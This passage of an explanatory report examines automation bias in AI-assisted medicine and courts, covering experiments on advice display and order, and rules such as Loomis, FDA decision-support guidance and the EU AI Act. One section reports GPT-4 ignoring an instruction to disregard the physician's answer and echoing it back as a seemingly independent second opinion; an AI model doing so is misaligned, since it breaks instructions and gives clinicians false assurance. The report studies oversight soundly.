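| Separate assessments added | 74.7% | 35.8% |
| No explanation | 69.9% | 40.0% |
| Explanation added | 74.6% | 37.7% |

Splitting the advice lowered overrides of wrong advice by 6.1 percentage points (p = 0.040). Explanations raised acceptance of right advice about as much as splitting did, but their effect on overrides of wrong advice could easily be due to chance. People who saw both split advice and explanations overrode wrong advice least often, 35.4% of the time, compared with 43.8% for people who saw neither.

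Splitting changed participants' decisions only when the two assessments of a car agreed, although the display was supposed to help when the assessments disagreed. Participants treated agreement as proof and followed the advice more often.

It can be reasonable to trust advice more when two assessments agree. Suppose two independent assessments are each right 75% of the time. Both are right in 56.25% of cases and both wrong in 6.25%, so when they agree, they are right 56.25 ÷ 62.5 = 90% of the time. In this experiment, however, the researchers had chosen the cars so that the combined advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed, and participants had no way to know this. Their added confidence was therefore false assurance, but it might be justified with another system, depending on how independent the assessments are. Two assessments by the same language model may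 well repeat the same mistake.

Average accuracy again showed the opposite pattern. It was 61.8% with the combined advice alone and 66.9% with both additions, because the AI was right more often than the participants. Someone who accepted every recommendation would have scored 75%. Average accuracy may be all that matters when the decision is about a used car.

The preprint proposes three changes: showing the separate assessments only when they conflict, stating what a conflict means for the system's reliability, and explaining the conflict rather than arguing for each side. The first change would remove the persuasive display of agreement, but it wouldn't be enough alone because participants didn't use disagreement when they saw it.

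### Whether the AI or the physician should go first

In several of these designs, experts give their own answer before seeing any advice. The usual reason is to prevent anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. The argument against this order is that early advice can suggest a diagnosis the physician would not have considered.

*Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses*, a 2021 randomised study of physicians, reports that 70.2% of the diagnoses written by physicians with an AI's list appeared on that list, compared with 55.1% of those written by physicians without it. The difference was 10.2 points for the physicians' most likely diagnosis and 18.6 points for their third, so the list affected the alternatives they considered more than their first choice. A wider range of alternatives could be useful if the additions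 were good. But when the list was wrong, 56% of the diagnoses by physicians who had it still appeared on it. Physicians without the list often had the same ideas, so 56% overstates the list's influence.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) directly tested the order in which the AI and the physician give their answers. The 70 US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, had an hour to work through up to six written cases. All used a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to act as a colleague. In one group, the AI gave its diagnoses and next steps before the physicians wrote theirs. In the other, physicians first answered using conventional resources such as PubMed, then pasted the case and their answers into the system and could revise their answers.

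The system also produced a table showing whether each diagnosis came from the physician, the AI or both, with the evidence for and against it. The system showed this table immediately to physicians who had answered first, while the others could choose to see it. The trial therefore varied how physicians got the table as well as who answered first.

| | Average score | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|
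| Conventional resources only | 75% | – |
| Physician first, then AI | 82% | 688 seconds |
| AI first, then physician | 85% | 631 seconds |

The two orders differed by about three points, which could be chance (95% confidence interval from 1.7 points in favour of answering first to 7.6 in favour of AI first). On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16). Answering first also took 57 seconds longer. This difference was not significant, but it grew to 92 seconds when the researchers left out six physicians who had not followed the procedure. At that rate, a physician with 20 such cases would need an extra half hour.

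Everett and colleagues did not report results separately for right and wrong advice, so the trial can't show which order is safer. GPT-4 alone scored 87% or 90% (the paper gives both figures) and did at least as well as physicians in either group. With a model that good, early advice can raise the average score even if physicians follow it when it is wrong. Among physicians who answered first, seeing the AI's output improved the score for the final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered it in 12, usually by a single point. Wrong advice may have caused some of those 12 drops, though a physician can also make a bad revision after good advice.

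The trial revealed that when the physician answers first, the AI may anchor on the physician's diagnoses, a problem that experiments with planted advice can't detect. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's own analysis included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician had gone first, but only 3% of the time when the AI had. The model was instructed to ignore the physician's answer but didn't always do so. A physician with a wrong diagnosis may then get it back from the AI as an apparently independent second opinion, which makes the false assurance particularly convincing.

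The AI may have partly repeated what physicians had told it, so those who answered first would have received a worse second opinion. This may also explain part of the advantage of AI-first use. Software could prevent the problem by storing the AI's analysis before giving the AI the physician's answer, and showing a comparison only once it has both. Instructing the model to ignore the physician's answer is a much weaker safeguard than withholding it.

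Experts can also benefit from an AI's wider list of diagnoses after they have given their own answer. Physicians who had already answered raised their score for the final diagnosis and next steps by 14.9 points after seeing the AI's output. In the dermatology experiment, the order made little difference to average accuracy, although laypeople who saw the AI first seemed to defer to it more. When wrong advice could do serious harm and there is enough time, independent answers followed by a comparison look like the better default.

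The trial didn't isolate the effect of the comparison table, because both groups had access to it. Everett and colleagues credit their collaborative design with the improvement, since an earlier trial with the same cases found no significant benefit from ordinary GPT-4. But 32% of physicians in the earlier trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in this one, which may account for part of the difference. At least 95% of physicians in each group said they would use the system in their daily work, and about the same share said its recommendations increased their confidence in their diagnoses. It is unclear how much of that increase was justified, because the trial didn't compare confidence after right and wrong advice.

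### Showing how sure the model is

A confidence display should lead experts to check the advice most likely to be wrong. This works only if the confidence is calibrated, meaning that advice labelled 90% is right about nine times in ten. Fregosi summarises a study by her group in which well-calibrated scores improved accuracy and made people less likely to accept wrong advice or reject right advice. Badly calibrated scores led people to follow flawed advice or disregard good advice.

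Even so, people may not use the AI's stated confidence. In the meal experiment, one group saw it whenever the AI was unsure, but they did no better when the advice was wrong than people who saw only the explanation. Among the medical students in Wuhan, seeing probabilities helped somewhat when the model was wrong but lowered accuracy when it was right.

The most relevant evidence for clinicians comes from the Lahore group's trial in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, where physicians scored higher if they also saw traffic-light colours and the model's test results. Only the colours varied from case to case, so they probably account for most of the difference. But the trial can't separate the two effects because the physicians saw both together.

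### Telling experts where a model fails

A general warning that AI makes mistakes gives a physician no reason to doubt one recommendation more than another. Everett and colleagues reminded all their participants that the system could be wrong, so their trial can't show whether the reminder helped. A warning about which cases a model handles badly could be more useful. Liu and colleagues' bail model, for example, was more accurate than unaided laypeople for older defendants but not for defendants under 25, who were missing from its training data. Someone who knew this would have good reason to use the predictions for older defendants and ignore them for younger ones, without finding the flaw in any single prediction.

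That argument rests on the model's accuracy, and people might not follow such a warning even if it appeared on screen. A warning also works only for weaknesses that somebody has already found. The pneumonia predictor that really detected age would have been much less dangerous with a label disclosing this, but a hospital that knew about the problem would have switched it off. Disclosure is therefore most useful for a limited weakness in a system otherwise worth keeping. The warning has to appear with the affected cases, because a physician is unlikely to remember a line in the manual when a patient in the affected age group comes in.

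### Withholding advice when the model is unsure

Software can also withhold advice when its predictions are uncertain. When the Michigan team hid wrong predictions, accuracy partly recovered, but clinicians left more patients untreated than they had without AI. Perhaps some of them read more into a missing prediction than the designers intended, taking it as a sign that the patient was not clearly ill.

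Withholding advice has a cost even if nobody misreads the message, because some of the hidden advice would have been right. Suppose right advice raises an expert's accuracy by *G* points and wrong advice lowers it by *H* points. If advice has probability *a* of being right, showing it lowers expected accuracy when:

*a* × *G* < (1 − *a*) × *H*

The software should therefore withhold advice when *a* is below *H* ÷ (*G* + *H*). In the meal experiment, explained advice raised accuracy by about 32 points when it was right and lowered it by 41 when it was wrong, so the threshold is 41 ÷ 73, or about 56%. With a forcing function, the gain was about 27 points and the loss 22, so the threshold falls to about 45%. People who are better at rejecting wrong advice can safely be shown more advice. The threshold rises if the errors that advice causes matter more than the errors it corrects, as they might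 for a dangerous drug.

The calculation assumes that *G* and *H* are the same for every case and that the software has the correct value of *a*. The second assumption is often harder to meet. On the Wuhan students' drug questions, GPT-4o was barely more accurate than usual when its confidence was high, so a rule based on that confidence would have hidden few of its errors from the students. The Michigan researchers avoided this problem only by using the true diagnoses to decide what to hide.

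### From laypeople to clinicians and judges

The clearest evidence that an interface reduces or increases overreliance comes from experiments in which laypeople judged meals and used cars. The experiments with physicians show that they can work with reference images, rival evidence and comparison tables, and that some of these raise scores. Only the traffic-light and withheld-advice trials deliberately tested a safeguard against wrong recommendations. A hospital that adopted forcing functions because of the meal experiment, hoping its clinicians would accept fewer errors, would be extrapolating from laypeople to clinicians. Clinicians know far more about X-rays than most people know about carbohydrates, which should help them use the extra thinking time, but they have less time to spare.

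None of these experiments had judges as participants. Buçinca and colleagues chose meals partly because judges and clinicians are hard and expensive to recruit.

Answering first would be simple to try in a bail court. After hearing the lawyers, a judge could privately note a provisional decision, then read the risk score and make the final decision. The notes would show how often the score changed the judge's mind and in which direction, which could only be inferred in the Dane County trial by comparing groups. They wouldn't show whether a detained defendant would have come back to court. A judge who has written down a decision may also be reluctant to change it, so some good advice would go unused.

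AI-generated arguments for both sides would add less in a courtroom where a prosecutor and a defence lawyer already make them. They might be more useful when a judge decides from written documents without a hearing, or when one party has no lawyer. But a program that produced the missing side's argument would have to cite real cases, and someone would still have to check them.

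## Legal rules that rely on experts reviewing the reasons

Hospitals and courts can choose whether to adopt such interfaces, but several legal rules already rely on an expert to review the reasons for an AI recommendation and reject it if the reasons are poor. These include a Wisconsin court ruling on risk scores at sentencing, US device law on clinical software, and the EU's AI Act, which applies to both medicine and the courts.

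These rules have purposes besides catching errors. Even a reason that did not help the judge may let a defendant dispute a score or let an appeals court review the sentence.

### A secret formula at sentencing

In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled on a judge's use of risk scores in sentencing. Prosecutors accused Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge received a presentence report with scores from COMPAS, a risk assessment tool made by Northpointe. Loomis scored high on all three of its scales, which cover pretrial, general and violent reoffending. The judge ruled out probation, citing the scores, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, and sentenced him to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

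Northpointe treated its formula as a trade secret. Loomis argued that this violated his right to a sentence based on accurate information, because he couldn't check how COMPAS had turned his history into a score. The court disagreed because Loomis had the same report as the judge, including 21 questions and answers about his record (one answer listed 12 earlier arrests), and could have challenged any wrong answers.

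The court accepted a list of inputs as a sufficient explanation. Like Green and Chen's lists, it could reveal a wrong entry. But it didn't show which facts had raised or lowered the score, so Loomis couldn't argue that COMPAS gave his arrests too much weight. Risk scores can be based on public rules, as the Public Safety Assessment's are.

The secrecy also hampered the court. Loomis believed COMPAS counted being male as a risk factor, while the state believed it only compared men with other men. Nobody in the courtroom could settle the question, but the court approved the use of gender anyway, reasoning that it made the scores more accurate. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the judges had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS worked and got few answers. The court had also refused to accept a brief from Northpointe.

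### The written warnings

The court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores within limits. A score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision. The judge must also name other factors that independently support the sentence. Every presentence report with a COMPAS score must list these limits and warn the judge that:

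- Northpointe has not disclosed how COMPAS weighs factors or calculates scores.
- The scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have questioned whether COMPAS rates too many minority offenders as high-risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin.
- Northpointe developed COMPAS for corrections staff, not for sentencing.

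These warnings are reasons to doubt COMPAS in general, and only the one about minority offenders suggests which scores might be wrong and in which direction. Wisconsin's corrections department expected its staff to disagree with the scores in about 10% of cases, but a judge who overrode a random 10% of the scores would correct few errors.

Loomis's own sentencing suggests that a warning may have little effect. His report already included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine the severity of a sentence or whether an offender is incarcerated. The prosecutor still used them to argue the case, and the judge still cited them. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence partly because the judge later said that it would have been the same without COMPAS. That may be true, but what people say about how much they rely on a system is a poor guide to how often they follow it.

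Chief Justice Patience Roggensack added that judges may consider COMPAS but not rely on it. The Wisconsin Department of Justice's *Brief in Opposition* (2017) made the same distinction when Loomis asked the US Supreme Court to hear his case, which the Court declined to do. The distinction is hard to enforce because nobody else can observe how much weight a judge gives a score. Loomis's judge said that the scores had reinforced a view based on other facts. If COMPAS was a poor guide to Loomis's risk, the scores gave the judge false assurance without changing the sentence.

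In *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations*, Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021) tested the warnings on 878 Americans with jury experience, who considered bail in 50 past cases with known outcomes. The warnings changed participants' confidence and their estimates of the risk of reoffending, but not their bail decisions. Participants also got no better at identifying the defendants who reoffended within two years. Plainer wording and information about the low accuracy of the predictions made essentially no difference.

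A yes-or-no decision can hide a change of opinion. Someone who refuses bail whenever they put the risk above 50% will still refuse it if a warning lowers their estimate from 70% to 60%. The length of a prison sentence might be more sensitive to such a change, and judges might take an official warning more seriously than laypeople do. But these results give little reason to expect the warnings to help judges recognise bad scores.

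The ruling does more for defendants' rights and accountability. The list of questions lets a defendant correct the record, and judges must name independent factors, which an appeals court can review. Abrahamson also wanted to require judges to discuss the instrument's strengths and weaknesses on the record. That requirement would make it harder for judges to mention a score only in passing, although a judge could write a careful discussion and still misjudge the defendant.

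### When an explanation exempts clinical software from device rules

In US medical law, a sufficient explanation can help keep software from being regulated as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision-support software that meets four conditions. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets them in non-binding guidance, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026):

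- The software doesn't analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace.
- It works with medical information, such as patient records and clinical guidelines.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
- Its purpose is to let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the recommendation itself.

The first condition excludes the image models in the mammography, chest X-ray and dermatology experiments from the exemption. They would be devices no matter what explanations came with them, and a device may need FDA clearance or approval before sale. A text-based assistant such as CORA might qualify for the exemption.

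For the fourth condition, the FDA recommends telling clinicians which data the software uses, how it works, how its developers tested it, and which relevant facts about the patient are missing. Two of the FDA's examples are programs that rank treatments using a database of clinical studies, one for cancer and the other for depression. The FDA mentions no difference in accuracy between them. The cancer program is not a device, because it identifies the full study reports and the studies that best match the patient. The depression program does neither, so it is a device.

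For the cancer program, the clinician's review therefore replaces the regulator's. The FDA says developers may sometimes need usability testing to find out whether they meet the condition, but it sets no minimum share of wrong recommendations that clinicians must catch.

The CORA experiment is a fair test of this approach because the physicians had to review every cited passage. They still usually gave up a correct answer when they thought a passage supported CORA's wrong one, so reviewing the basis for a recommendation evidently doesn't always prevent errors. A language model's explanation of how a recommendation fits a patient may also be plausible without reflecting how the model reached it.

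The FDA also excludes software for time-critical decisions, reasoning that automation bias increases when clinicians have no time to consider other information. That is sensible, but more time is not enough to prevent the bias. Physicians in the Lahore trial had an average of 12.5 minutes per case and were still misled by the errors in altered ChatGPT advice.

### The 2026 revision

The FDA revised its guidance on January 6, 2026, without asking for public comment. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call skipping this step unusual for changes of that size. Commissioner Makary said the aim was to cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation. The agency issued a minor correction on January 29.

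Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that the FDA moved the limit on time-critical software from the third condition to the fourth without changing its overall approach. The agency still hasn't defined "time-critical", though its examples help somewhat. Software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease can avoid enforcement, but software that predicts a heart problem within 24 hours can't.

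The FDA generally expects exempt software to offer options, because a single specific instruction might replace the clinician's judgement. Under the current guidance, it doesn't intend to enforce device rules against software that gives one recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. But a list isn't necessarily safer. In the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists followed wrong advice most often when it came first in a list of five.

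This rule mainly serves to catch errors and maintain professional responsibility, since it leaves the decision to the clinician. It also spares developers of simple guideline tools the cost of device regulation. It gives patients no right to an explanation, so it does little to help them contest a decision.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act places duties on the makers and users of "high-risk" systems. Article 13, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires makers to design these systems so that users can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe the system's accuracy and limitations and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. This information may be more useful than a reason beside every recommendation, which Article 13 doesn't require. A judge could learn from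 the instructions about a weakness like that of Liu and colleagues' bail model on younger defendants, which a list of factors wouldn't reveal.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The design must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the only psychological bias the Act names.

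Being aware of automation bias doesn't necessarily prevent it. The altered advice in Lahore misled physicians who had all taken a course on evaluating language models critically. Makers also control only part of the problem, because they design the screen but the hospital decides how many scans a radiologist must read in a day.

Article 86 lets people demand an explanation when an organisation makes a decision about them based on certain high-risk systems. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Because it comes after the decision, it can't help a judge or doctor decide, but it can help the person affected choose whether to appeal.

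The Act covers clinical and judicial systems through Annex III, which lists uses, and Annex I, which lists product laws, including those on medical devices.

| System | List | Articles 13 and 14 apply from | Covered by Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools that help judges research or interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case | Annex III | December 2, 2027 | Yes |
| Tools that help law enforcement assess the risk of reoffending | Annex III | December 2, 2027 | Yes |
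| Emergency patient triage | Annex III | December 2, 2027 | Yes |
| AI medical devices that need an outside conformity assessment | Annex I | August 2, 2028 | No, unless Annex III also covers the use |

A risk score for a bail judge would probably belong in the first row. Most diagnostic imaging software belongs in the last row, so a patient could not use Article 86 to ask what part it played in a diagnosis. The boundaries are not fully settled. The European Commission's guidelines on classifying high-risk systems were still a draft in July 2026, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026).

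Both dates come from an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026, and appear in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. The right to an explanation is in Article 86, which is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, so it is less certain that the amendment delayed that right too.

Articles 13 and 14 of the EU AI Act are mainly meant to prevent harm, while Article 86 is meant to help people contest decisions and hold decision-makers accountable. Evidence that explanations don't help experts would weaken the case for relying on human oversight, but the reasons for Article 86 would still apply.

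### Explanation duties or tests of human performance

EPIC is a privacy organisation that advocates algorithmic transparency. Its *Wisconsin Supreme Court Upholds Use of Sentencing Algorithms, But Recognizes Risks* (2016) quotes the law professor Danielle Citron, who called the court's faith in secret techniques "unwarranted" and warned that people tend to rely on automated decisions even when they suspect a malfunction. Her warning is a good reason to distrust secret scores, but it also suggests that disclosing the formula to judges would not be enough.

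The stronger argument for requiring explanations is that they help people other than the decision-maker find errors. A defendant who sees the facts behind a score can correct any that are wrong, much as the parties caught the judges' errors in the CorMedix case and *Shahid v. Esaam*. Performance tests can't replace the right to an explanation, because even if they showed that judges rejected 80% of wrong scores, defendants whose wrong scores were accepted would still need a way to object.

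Others argue that lawmakers should instead demand evidence of results. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) warned against requiring explanations for clinical AI, because existing methods could not reliably explain individual decisions. They recommended thorough validation instead. Ben Green, who ran the bail experiment with Chen, similarly argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that an agency should have to show that its proposed form of human oversight works before using an algorithm.

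The clinical experiments are a reason to test people as well as models. Testing GPT-4o alone would not have shown that its reasons made the students in Wuhan less accurate when it was wrong. A suitable test would give the intended users right and wrong recommendations, with and without explanations, and record their answers before and after the advice. To measure a relative self-reliance of 80% to within five percentage points, a company would need about 250 cases in which the clinician was first right and the AI wrong. If each clinician had 12 such cases, the company would need about 20 clinicians, or more if some are consistently easier to mislead.

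The results of such tests may not hold after a software update, or after a year of routine use has made clinicians complacent. The tests are also much harder to design for judges, because judicial decisions often have no known right answer. Courts could still test whether judges notice errors planted in case files. The federal courts' interim guidance on generative AI recommends verifying the AI's output but doesn't call for evidence that judges and staff do so successfully.

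Lawmakers could adopt both requirements without major changes to existing rules. The FDA could make usability tests with planted errors a normal part of its fourth condition, and European regulators could interpret "effectively" in Article 14 as requiring similar evidence.

The two requirements would conflict only if the law made every decision-maker look at an explanation that tests had shown to be harmful. Such a law would also rule out the proposal by Khanna and colleagues to show explanations selectively. A better rule would have the hospital or court keep a record of the inputs and reasons for patients, defendants, auditors and appeals courts, and show the clinician or judge whichever display led to the fewest serious errors in tests. A judge would still have to disclose anything that influenced the decision, because a defendant can't respond to information that only the judge has seen.
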